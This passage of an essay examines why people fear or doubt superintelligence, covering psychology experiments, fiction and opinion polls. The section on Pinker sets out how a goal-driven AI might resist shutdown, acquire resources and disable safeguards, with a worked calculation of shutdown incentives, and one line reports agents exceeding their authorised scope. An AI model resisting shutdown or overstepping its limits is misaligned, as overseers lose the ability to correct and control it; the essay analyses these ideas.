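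Berent also cited the weaknesses of AI in 2020 as evidence that a takeover was not near. For instance, when someone asked Siri for restaurants that were not McDonald's, it listed nearby McDonald's. Current systems handle such requests easily, so that part of her argument is outdated. She accepts that her psychological explanation doesn't prove a robot rebellion impossible.

### Pinker's argument about dominance

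*What do psychologists think about machines that think?* (Rhodes, 2015) reports a different explanation from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker argued that an intelligent system could be fully capable of solving problems and have no desire to kill or dominate anyone. He asked why such a system would want to disable its safeguards, and found it bizarre to suppose that engineers would not build any. Michael Shermer, founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued similarly that evolution gave humans their emotions and that machines would not have them.

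Pinker is right that intelligence and ambition are different things. People who assume that a very intelligent machine would resent taking orders are probably expecting it to react as a person would.

But according to the usual argument for danger, a system could be dangerous without an urge to dominate, because resources and continued operation are useful for most goals. Suppose developers ask a system to design a malaria vaccine. The project has an 80% chance of success if the system keeps running and a 5% chance if they switch it off and leave the work to others. If the system values only success, it does better by preventing the shutdown. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to prove a theorem or raise a company's profits. Extra money and computers would also improve its chances, so it has a reason to acquire them. It has a reason to disable any safeguard that stands in its way,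 which answers Pinker's question.

Developers could try to make the system value obedience as well. Let success be worth 1 to the system and let resisting a shutdown cost it $c$. It will accept the shutdown if

$$0.05 > 0.80 - c, \quad \text{that is, if } c > 0.75$$

A penalty of 0.5 would therefore fail, although it might have made the system obey when less was at stake. Developers would have to give obedience enough weight for situations they had not foreseen, and confirm that training had produced that preference.

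Defenders of Pinker can reply that real systems may not pursue any goal so single-mindedly. A system that worked on the vaccine for an afternoon and then stopped, whatever the result, would have little reason to resist anyone. The dispute is about what kind of system training produces, and neither side can settle it by describing the other's psychology. Engineers will surely build safeguards, as Pinker expected, but a superintelligence might get around them.

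Rhodes also reports the views of two other psychologists, Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin, who imagined machines that controlled their own access to electricity and internet bandwidth. Machines whose programs made them more efficient and productive would survive, and the most successful would form alliances. Competition could lead machines to seek resources even without a human-style drive for rank, but Tracy and Laurin thought it might also lead them to feel empathy and protect people.

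In 2026 AI agents acted outside their authorised scope in real computer systems, so concern about control now has evidence apart from intuition.

### Systems with no face, body or voice

In *Matter over mind?* (2020), Stein, Appel and colleagues introduced people to digital agents that appeared either as text or as a realistic human figure, and described each as either a set of simple algorithms or a complex AI. The simple agent made people uncomfortable only when it had a humanlike body, whereas the complex AI seemed eerie in both forms. Together with Gray and Wegner's supercomputer experiment, this result suggests that a machine without a face or body can still disturb people.

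A machine needs to give people some reason to think about its mind before mind perception can make them averse to it. Participants in these experiments either had a description of the machine's mental abilities or interacted with it. A superintelligence that managed an electricity grid and communicated only through tables of figures would give the public few such reasons. Mind perception therefore predicts little aversion to it, even though it could do as much damage as a talking robot if its goals were wrong. Conversely, hardly anyone wants to ban robot puppies, although one named Jennie seemed more capable of feeling than any other AI system in Ladak and colleagues' study.

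Mind perception can help explain why people feel uneasy with a machine that sympathises with them or seems afraid, but it explains much less of the opposition to superintelligence. Campaigners who fear a loss of control object to a system that silently manages a power grid as much as to a robot that expresses sympathy. A developer could make a system less eerie by having it speak flatly and deny having feelings, but this would not make it easier to switch off.

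## How stories and culture shape the reaction, and what surveys find

Nobody has met a superintelligence, so people picture one by borrowing from stories and the machines they know. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, traces imaginative thinking about intelligent machines back at least to Homer's *Iliad*, from around 800 BCE, in which the smith god Hephaestus has loyal golden servants that can think and speak. Most of the famous later stories are also about servants, though disobedient or dangerous ones, and only a few are about a mind better than a human's.

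### Rebellious servants and superior minds

In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life with holy words. Jacob Grimm published a version in 1808 in which a golem does the housework but grows larger every day. Its frightened master can no longer reach the word on its forehead that keeps it alive, so he orders it to pull off his boots. When it bends down, he erases a letter, and the golem collapses into a heap of clay that crushes him. The golem cannot speak and obeys its master exactly, but its size makes it dangerous.

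The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is intelligent. It learns to speak by secretly watching a family and goes on to read Milton. It turns violent after its maker abandons it and people recoil from it. Victor Frankenstein starts to build it a mate, then destroys her, partly because he fears that their descendants could threaten the human race. The novel therefore contains a fear of extinction, but the creature surpasses people in strength and endurance, not intelligence.

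Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. His robots are artificial workers who kill every human being except one. They have excellent memories, but according to the factory's manager they never think of anything new. After their victory they find that the formula for making robots has been burned, and they beg the last man alive to rediscover it because they can't work it out themselves, as a superintelligence could.

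Samuel Butler described something much closer to superintelligence in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. He observed that machines were improving far faster than animals ever had, and concluded that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. In his letter nobody mistreats a machine, no machine rebels, and the machines treat people kindly because they need somebody to feed and repair them. Butler still ended by urging his readers to destroy every machine, and in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) a whole nation has destroyed most of its own. He was at least partly joking, but he is the only one of these four writers and legends concerned with humanity losing its rank.

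People often merge the two kinds of story, although they suggest different remedies. Kinder treatment might have prevented the revolts in *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, but it would make no difference in Butler's letter, where the machines simply get better. Steven Pinker's complaint that people project human ambition onto machines applies well to Čapek's robots, who want to be masters, but hardly at all to Butler's machines.

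Superior minds are more common in later science fiction. *Artificial intelligence in fiction* mentions Stanisław Lem's Golem XIV, a supercomputer that stops helping people win wars because it considers war illogical, and Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question", in which a computer outlives humanity while it works on a problem. Neither computer attacks anyone. *The Terminator* combines superior intelligence with hostility, since its military computer network decides to exterminate people. But the plot needs human fighters who could win, and they would have little chance against a system that could out-plan every general. Films like this probably make a hostile machine seem more likely than it is, and a superintelligent one seem easier to beat than it would be.

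### Hopes and fears in 300 works

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works about AI and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
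| Gratification: machines that fulfil people's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: machines turning against people |

Whether each hope turns into its matching fear depends on who controls the machine. A machine that does all of a woman's work is a luxury if she owns it but a disaster if her employer does. A robot army reassures a government only while the robots obey.

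This scheme has no separate category for wounded pride. Obsolescence comes closest, but a person can be redundant without feeling inferior. *R.U.R.* and *Frankenstein* fit easily into the uprising category, but Butler's letter is harder to place because it mixes obsolescence with the loss of control. The scheme suggests that being outranked is a minor theme in the literature, though other scholars might have grouped the same 300 works differently. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata*, for example, responds with a gendered reading of the scheme. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the anthropologist Beth Singler says that most stories about AI are by and for young white men. The scheme may therefore reflect the hopes and fears of a fairly narrow group.

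*Scary Robots* asked people who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, gave them a working definition, and then had them evaluate eight claims based on the eight hopes and fears. The order matters because someone who describes AI as a walking robot probably has a film character in mind when judging the claims.

### Do stories cause the fear?

Stories could make people afraid or give them a way to talk about fears they already have. Newspaper reports on the first electronic computers seem to show both. According to Oxford University Press (2018), journalists in the 1940s warned that humans might become extinct, "victims of their own brain products", or sink to pushing buttons for an "aristocracy of super-minds". They also predicted that thinking machines would make many workers redundant. The computers of the time could only calculate, so the super-minds must have come from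 imagination. But one newspaper conveyed how frightening Alan Turing's ACE computer was by comparing it to the atom bomb, which was real and recent.

The 1940s reports are also some of the best early evidence of injured pride. One paper used the phrase "moronic button-pusher", which describes someone who has been humiliated as well as put out of a better job. But the reports mention pride alongside extinction and unemployment, and readers had reason to care about all three.

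Specialists borrow from fiction too. Dihal told the University of Cambridge that a 100-page US Navy report referred to the laws of robotics, which Asimov invented as a storytelling device.

To find out whether stories cause fear, researchers have to randomly assign people to read or watch them, since people who already worry about robots may seek out films on the subject. There are few such experiments, and none of the well-known ones concerns superintelligence. The psychologists Martina Mara and Markus Appel reported in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015) that people who read a science-fiction story before meeting a humanlike robot found it less eerie than people who hadn't. A result from one story and one robot can't support a general conclusion, but it counts against the idea that fiction about machines always frightens people. A better test of how stories affect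 views on superintelligence would randomly assign people to read Butler's letter, a scene from *R.U.R.* or a story without machines, then ask them a month later whether they supported a ban.

Old stories also can't easily explain recent changes in opinion. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in its April 2025 poll. *The Terminator* was equally famous on both dates, but AI and the news about it had changed. In a September poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Fiction may still influence how people interpret such news. The Minnesota truck driver who brought up *Terminator* to the Los Angeles Times added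 that "people relate to that".

### Is the fear Western?

Some writers think that only Western cultures fear intelligent machines, and contrast them with Japan. One explanation is that Shinto and Buddhism distinguish less sharply between living beings and objects, so a machine with a mind is less offensive, whereas Christianity reserves the creation of minds for God. Another is that Japanese children grew up with friendly robots in comics. Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy, about a robot child who protects people, began in 1952, and Doraemon, about a robot cat who helps a schoolboy, followed in 1969.

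Measurements fit this explanation poorly. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a survey of negative attitudes to robots among 467 people from seven countries. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative. About half the participants came from online communities of people interested in Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the samples don't represent whole nations. But a large cultural difference of the expected kind should still have appeared.

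More recent research has not settled the question. In a 2023 article, Kai Chi Yam and colleagues proposed, as explanations for researchers to test, that history, religion and greater exposure to robots may make Asians more accepting of machines than Westerners. Xiao Ge and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, found that European Americans cared more about controlling AI, while Chinese participants cared more about feeling connected to it. The study did not ask about superintelligence. If the difference holds for much more capable systems, Chinese respondents might be less alarmed by a superintelligence that nobody could command, though it would be hard to feel connected to one that ignored people.

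Friendly robots in fiction are limited as evidence in the same way. Doraemon is a companion who doesn't try to do physics better than every physicist, so someone who loves him could still dread a machine that did.

International surveys show that attitudes to AI vary widely between countries, though they don't divide simply between East and West. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Greece and Brazil were mainly concerned, compared with only 16% in South Korea. National income explains little of this pattern, because Americans are much more concerned than South Koreans although both countries are rich, and Brazilians are about as concerned as Americans despite being much poorer.

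Trust in government may explain more. In the same survey, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22% of Greeks. People who expect competent regulation have less to fear from a powerful technology, whatever stories they grew up with. But enthusiasm could also produce the trust, since people who like AI may think it is easy to regulate.

Experience with AI may also affect attitudes. In Bartneck and colleagues' study, people who had interacted with an Aibo had more positive attitudes, although owning one made no further difference. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that 39% of people in the United States who used AI daily supported developing it without restrictions, as did 52% of those who worked on AI. The cause is uncertain here too, since people who like a technology use it more and are more likely to take a job building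 it.

The newest international poll covers only Western countries. Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. In each country, between 45% and 51% thought AI was already good enough and wanted a pause in developing more powerful systems, while 31% to 40% wanted development to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. The difference between those two countries is smaller than the political divide in the United States, where 58% of voters on the left and 44% on the right wanted a pause, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). This suggests that national culture is not the main influence, though the six countries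 may be too alike for culture to matter.

People outside those countries also fear losing control of AI. In early November 2026, the polling company Russian Field and the science outlet Naked Science asked 1,800 Russian adults online whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% considered them definitely justified and 41% rather justified, while 31% thought them exaggerated. Russians over 60 were the most likely to take the danger seriously (68%), and those under 30 the least (49%). Russia shares much of its literature with the rest of Europe, so this poll is a weaker test than one in Japan, India or Nigeria would be. The question was also about control, which people could worry about losing without minding that a machine was cleverer than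 they were.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and its poll

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, and it had more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The early signatories had little in common politically. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Prince Harry and his wife, the conservative commentators Bannon and Glenn Beck, a papal adviser, and former national security officials. They probably signed for different reasons, perhaps concern for human dignity in a priest's case and fear of losing a war in an admiral's.

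Public support is one of the institute's conditions for lifting the prohibition, so its campaigners can cite opinion polls in their case. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, cited its own poll in the announcement by Hardin. He said that nobody building these systems had asked humanity for permission, but that the institute had, "and they think it's unacceptable".

The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Before answering, they read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. Examples included solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for centuries and outmanoeuvring human organisations. Respondents therefore had a much clearer idea of what they were judging than people who had seen only the word "superintelligence".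 But they also read that many researchers expected the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to take perhaps months or even weeks, a disputed forecast that could make the technology sound harder to control.

In total, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Another 16% accepted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and most of the rest were ambivalent. Only 5% chose "as quickly as possible". The institute's president, Max Tegmark, used that result to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as quoted by Fortune (2025). His figure includes people who were ambivalent or unsure and people who accepted development through normal business processes, some of whom might not mind a race.

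Bryson Gillette also reported that people who knew more about AI were more opposed. Of those who scored highest on a test of what current systems can do, 72% were against developing superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. This is some evidence that public opposition isn't merely ignorance, but the test included questions about whether AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so high scores partly reflected knowledge of its dangers. Respondents who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more favourable to AI companies.

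### How wording changes the answer

Polls have found majorities against superintelligence since at least September 2023, when YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation (Vox, *AI that’s smarter than humans?*). The size of the majority varies with the question. *AI Principles* (2026) put the Statement's demand almost word for word to 1,004 likely voters in February. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June. In early September, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters at the end of that month (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How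 US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

| Date | Position put to respondents | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% |
| October 2025 | Nobody should develop superhuman AI, at all or until it is proven safe and controllable | 64% |
| February 2026 | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 69% |
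| June 2026 | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% |
| Early September 2026 | Pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% |
| Late September 2026 | Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% |

These figures come from different questions, so they don't show opposition rising and then falling. The June question drew 82% because both people who want no superintelligence and people who look forward to a safe one could agree with it. The late September question had no safety condition and drew the smallest majority, even though it followed weeks of alarming news. The question about the bill combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so supporters may have wanted only one of them. In February, respondents chose between several pairs of statements about AI and rated two principles about human control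 before they reached the Statement's demand. Some may have supported it to be consistent, having just agreed that humanity should stay in charge, though 24% were still not sure.

The June survey by the AI Policy Institute also shows that support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. Its pollsters described a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

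The two results are compatible, since people can prefer a ban to no regulation and still prefer standards to a ban. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% must have ranked the options this way, because 63% chose the ban over no regulation and 66% chose the standards over the ban. The standards were also described attractively, as preventing AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, and respondents could not say that they doubted any standard could do this. Campaigners for a ban can fairly cite the 63% as evidence that people reject unregulated development, but not as evidence that they prefer a ban to every other policy.

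Questions about extinction vary even more. The table compares three polls of Americans from September and October 2026: a Quinnipiac University Poll, the American part of Politico's survey, and an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
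| Politico | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| ABC | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Politico | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

All four results could be true of the same population. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may be very concerned, call the risk moderate, and deny that it is high. A journalist could pick one of these numbers to argue that the public is panicking, or another to argue that it is calm.

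Polls differ on which age groups worry most. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, the share more concerned than excited rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those over 64. In the ABC poll, Americans under 30 were the most likely to consider AI bad for society (65%, against 53% of people aged 40 and over). The institute surveyed volunteers from online panels, while ABC used Ipsos's standing panel. The polls also asked different questions, and a young person may be excited about a technology and still think it harms society.

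### The reasons people give

A 2025 Bryson Gillette survey asked how good various reasons were for not developing superhuman AI. Of those surveyed, 66% said the danger of it becoming impossible to control was a good reason, and the same share said so of human extinction. The figure was 65% for both the replacement of human decision-making and the concentration of power, and 64% for systems improving beyond human intervention. It was lowest, at 61%, for the transformation of human society and values. For expert-level AI, 61% considered mass unemployment a good reason.

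These ratings are too close to show much about which reason matters most. Many respondents may have rated all six reasons based on one overall opinion. Nearly a quarter called possible extinction a bad reason not to build superhuman AI. Few people are indifferent to extinction, so these respondents presumably thought it was unlikely.

Polls about AI in general separate the worries better. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and 62% a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Fear of misuse is separate from fear of being surpassed, because the threat comes from other people. Worry about jobs may also influence the other answers, since CBS News found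 that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of it too.

The reasons people give are therefore mostly about safety, control and jobs, and most of them concern realistic threats. But pollsters have seldom offered respondents other options. Bryson Gillette's list of risks did not include people no longer being the most intelligent beings, so respondents could not choose it. The closest item was the replacement of human decision-making, but people might object to that because they expect worse decisions.

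In Elon University's September 2025 poll, Americans expected AI's effect on each of 12 core human capacities, including social and emotional intelligence, to be more negative than positive over the next ten years. They were predicting that people would lose abilities, as drivers who rely on satellite navigation lose their sense of direction. This is different from the hurt pride of someone whose abilities are intact but no longer impressive, so the poll is not evidence that people feel AI threatens human distinctiveness.

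The 2025 poll offers a rough test of whether pride or fear drives the resistance, because a guarantee of safety should remove fear but not wounded pride. Thirty per cent of adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, which leaves about 34% who would accept it once it was proven safe and controllable. Slightly more than half of the opponents therefore said that safety would satisfy them, and if they meant it, wounded pride can't be their main reason. The 30% are harder to interpret, because their answer could reflect pride, religious conviction, fear for jobs, or a belief that nobody could ever prove such a system safe.

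A comparison with expert-level AI shows the same ambiguity. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 17% thought nobody should ever develop AI that matched skilled human experts, while 30% thought so of superhuman AI. The wounded-pride explanation predicts this increase, but a more powerful machine is also more dangerous, and respondents read that critics warned of "significant risks" from expert-level AI and "extreme risks" from superhuman AI. Pollsters could separate wounded pride from fear of danger by describing a superhuman system that could only answer questions in mathematics, and an expert-level one that controlled weapons.

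People may also be wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment published in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they mentioned its quality, and none mentioned its position. Similarly, someone who feels uneasy because she dislikes being outclassed by a machine could hear a campaigner talk about loss of control and sincerely give that as her reason.

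Other people may know that their pride is hurt and prefer not to admit it to a pollster. Researchers can get around this with a list experiment. They show half the respondents four ordinary worries about AI and ask only how many apply. The other half see the same four and a fifth, such as "I hate the thought of something cleverer than people". If the first group averages 2.3 worries and the second 2.7, about 40% of people share the fifth, though nobody has had to say so individually. The method would still miss pride that people don't recognise in themselves. To detect that, researchers would have to vary how superior the machine is while keeping its danger the same, and see whether support for a ban changes.

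## Disbelief, and whether explaining it refutes it

Some people don't expect superintelligence to arrive, and fear may be one reason. Alan Turing suspected this of people who denied that machines could think. In the article that introduced his test, Turing (1950) replied to nine objections to the idea of thinking machines. One, which he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be "too dreadful", so people should hope and believe that machines cannot think.

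Turing wrote that few people state this objection so openly, but that the thought behind it affects most of those who consider the subject. They like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer that superiority to be necessary, because then humans could never lose their position. He expected the feeling to be strong among intellectuals, who value the power of thinking more than others do. He thought the objection too weak to need refuting and suggested offering consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

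The objection fails as an argument, because how bad an event would be doesn't affect whether it can happen. But hardly anyone offers it as one. Turing was guessing at a feeling behind other arguments, such as the claim that only beings with souls can think, and he gave no evidence. Psychologists have since proposed several causes of disbelief, including fear.

### Misjudging growth

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate quantities that multiply by the same factor in each period. Suppose a disease starts with one patient and the number of cases doubles every day. On day 27, about 67 million people have it, less than 1% of a world population of 7.5 billion. A week later, everybody has it. Someone who expected each day of that week to add as many cases as day 27 did would predict only about 300 million.

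In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a doctoral dissertation that uses this example, Meikle (2018) tested the bias on 455 Americans. They imagined putting $1 in a bank and guessed, without calculating, how much they would have after 20 and 40 years. At 10% interest, the balance after 20 years is $6.73, and 61% of participants guessed too low. At 50%, it is about $3,325, and 98% guessed too low. The median error was $3,285, so a typical guess was about $40.

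People make similar mistakes about real events. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. Their guesses rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7%.

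*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) applies the bias to AI, arguing that people cannot grasp self-reinforcing progress. To support this, it cites well-known remarks about human judgement in general, but it does not test what people believe about AI.

Meikle did run such a test. He recruited 388 Americans and asked some of them when AI would be able to carry out most professions as well as a typical human. He then compared their median answers with those of experts in an earlier survey.

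| Chance that such AI exists | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2021 | 2022 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2055 | 2075 |

He had predicted that the public would give later dates than the experts, but the public gave earlier ones. Experts may share the bias, so both groups' dates could still be too late. But the result counts against the idea that ordinary people doubt advanced AI because they can't follow a curve that specialists can.

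Underestimating growth also doesn't explain why some people rule out superintelligence, since it should only lead them to expect it too late. In another of Meikle's studies, 52% of participants said that a computer would never write a blockbuster screenplay, and 73% said that one would never found a religion. People who answer "never" presumably think that machines lack something essential, however fast they improve.

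### What nobody has seen before

Turing's second explanation for disbelief did not involve fear. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each useful for one narrow purpose, and concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this with English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He also recalled that a few years earlier, people who heard what digital computers could do, but not how they worked, had refused to believe it.

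For most of history, people who expected the future to resemble the past were right. Meikle imagines a woman in the 1700s who travels mostly on foot and heats her home with a fire. Life 3,000 years earlier would not have surprised her much, but life 300 years later would have astonished her. She could not have known that the future was about to stop resembling the past.

Winikoff (2017), a professor of information science, appealed to precedent in arguing against sounding the alarm about superintelligence. He distinguished it from risks we know are possible, usually because they have happened before, such as an asteroid hitting the earth. He wrote that people could equally well worry about cats developing telepathy and taking over the world. This standard is too strict, because people applying it in 1940 would have dismissed the atomic bomb. But most predicted marvels never arrive, so it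 is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence when a claim has no precedent.

The evidence that unfamiliarity causes disbelief in superintelligence is anecdotal. Psychologists could test Turing's idea by telling one group what a superhuman system could do, and telling another group both what it could do and how it might work. If he was right, the second group should be more willing to believe in it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closest to this test. It gave AI experts short readings about the risks, which did not significantly change their views. But experts already know how the systems work, so the result is weak evidence about other people.

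### Unwelcome conclusions

Turing originally suspected people of motivated reasoning, which *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) defines as people's tendency to reach the conclusions they want to reach. Meikle tested this on beliefs about AI. He showed 639 Americans four statements about technology, such as that by 2060 computers and robots will be able to do most of the tasks people can do today. Some read only the statements, while others read versions that added a benefit, such as the freedom to pursue one's passions, or a harm, such as mass unemployment.

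On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 4.16 with the bare statements, 4.15 with those that added benefits and 3.66 with those that added harms. Wishful thinking would explain the drop, but so would an ordinary belief about economics. Someone who expects both capable robots and plenty of new jobs should accept the bare statement and reject the one about mass unemployment. A better experiment would ask people to write about either the benefits or the harms, then have everyone rate the same bare statement.

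Another of his experiments was closer to the idea of superintelligence. Participants chose how many times more intelligent humans were than computers, or computers than humans, and how fast computers were improving. Meikle then showed them what their own answers implied. If humans are 1,000 times more intelligent and computers improve by 50% a year, then after 50 years computers will be ahead by a factor of

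$$\frac{1.5^{50}}{1{,}000} \approx 640{,}000$$

Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans. Among all 802 participants, those who had compared computers with humans agreed slightly less with the result (4.29 against 4.54 on a seven-point scale). The gap was wider among the 318 who had chosen growth rates of 50% or more (4.31 against 4.89).

These participants had chosen the numbers themselves, so it is suspicious that they were less willing to accept the consequences for their own species. But they had only a few very rough options, such as 100, 1,000 or a million times. People who didn't trust their answers might have relied instead on the sensible idea that chimpanzees are easier to overtake. The average rating for humans was also above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so on the whole participants did not reject the idea that computers would overtake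 them.

Meikle and a colleague later published two experiments on these biases. In the University of Kansas article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, he suggested that people may be "sticking our head in the sand", the image Turing had used. The experiments suggest that dislike can weaken belief a little, but they don't show that it accounts for most disbelief.

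People can also protect themselves from bad news by not looking for it. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited disorder, decline the genetic test that would tell them whether they will develop it. Some people may avoid reading about superintelligence for the same reason, but this is extrapolated from medicine. Most Americans in a September 2026 poll said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, so they were not avoiding the subject altogether. Avoidance would also be more likely to leave people with no opinion than with a firm belief that superintelligence is impossible.

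### Is scepticism a stage of grief?

In late 2025, many commentators said that progress in AI was stalling and that investment in it was a bubble. Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who has warned about superintelligence for more than a decade, attributed these claims in Big Think to denial, the first stage of grief. He argued that society was starting to mourn the loss of its "cognitive supremacy". In a similar essay for VentureBeat, he called the talk of a bubble a "societal defense mechanism".

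Rosenberg gives evidence about AI but none about grief. He cites a survey from 2019 and 2020 in which computer scientists gave a 75% chance that AI would be able to write simple algorithms in Python by 2033. He points out that by 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had outperformed every human team on the problems from a world programming final. This is good evidence that forecasters had underestimated AI. But Rosenberg offers no interviews with sceptics, no measure of their distress, and no comparison between people who dread superintelligence and people who don't. He also mentions a simpler explanation, that the scepticism began when GPT-5 disappointed many casual users.

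Believing that AI is a bubble is a poor sign of denial, because it is a belief about prices. British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s, even though the railways changed the country. Someone could expect superintelligence within ten years and still think that AI companies are overvalued.

In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, the design theorist Bratton applies the five stages of grief that the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described in 1969 to reactions to AI. In Bratton's account, people who call AI glorified autocomplete are in denial, and people who set fire to a driverless car are angry. Those who trust laws and ethics boards are bargaining, those who expect extinction are depressed, and those who take comfort in believing machine intelligence was inevitable have reached acceptance. Bratton also adds AI to Freud's list of blows to human pride, calling it a "Copernican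 Trauma in the making".

Bratton is more cautious than Rosenberg. He calls the scheme "mere typology" rather than a psychological diagnosis, and says the stages come in no particular order. He also gives some credit to sceptics, whose precise criticism of older AI systems helped bring about today's methods. If the stages are only labels, he doesn't need evidence that anyone is grieving. But the labels still suggest that people are reacting to a loss instead of making a judgement. They also cover doubters, opponents, regulators, pessimists and enthusiasts, so no survey of opinion could count against the scheme. He reserves a separate category, "non-grief", for views like his own, much as Freud protected his theory from critics.

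Calling sceptics "in denial" also assumes that they are wrong. We can say that a woman is in denial about her husband's death only if we know that he is dead. The dispute is about whether superintelligence is coming, so calling sceptics "in denial" can't help to settle it.

### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. Applied to disbelief in superintelligence, it goes like this:

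1. People who doubt that superintelligence will come would hate it to come.
2. Their doubt comes from this dislike, not from evidence.
3. Disliking a technology has nothing to do with whether anyone will build it.
4. A belief is unjustified if its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true.
5. Therefore, their doubt is unjustified.

Even if all four premises were true, superintelligence might still never come. In the same way, a mother may believe her son is innocent only because she loves him, and he may still be innocent.

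A motive does affect how much weight we should give to someone's opinion. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that superintelligence will come, and then hear an expert say that it won't. We believe she would say this with a probability of 80% if it weren't coming and 40% if it were. Our estimate should fall to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 33\%$$

Now suppose we learn that she is so frightened of superintelligence that she would have said the same thing with 80% probability in either case. Her opinion is then not evidence either way, and our estimate should return to 50%. It should not rise above 50%, because learning that a witness is unreliable is not evidence for the opposite of what she said.

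The premises are also doubtful. The first is false for anyone who would welcome superintelligence but doesn't expect it, such as a patient who hopes for a cure but thinks the technology is a fantasy. The third is not quite true, because widespread dislike could lead governments to ban superintelligence and so help make the disbelief true.

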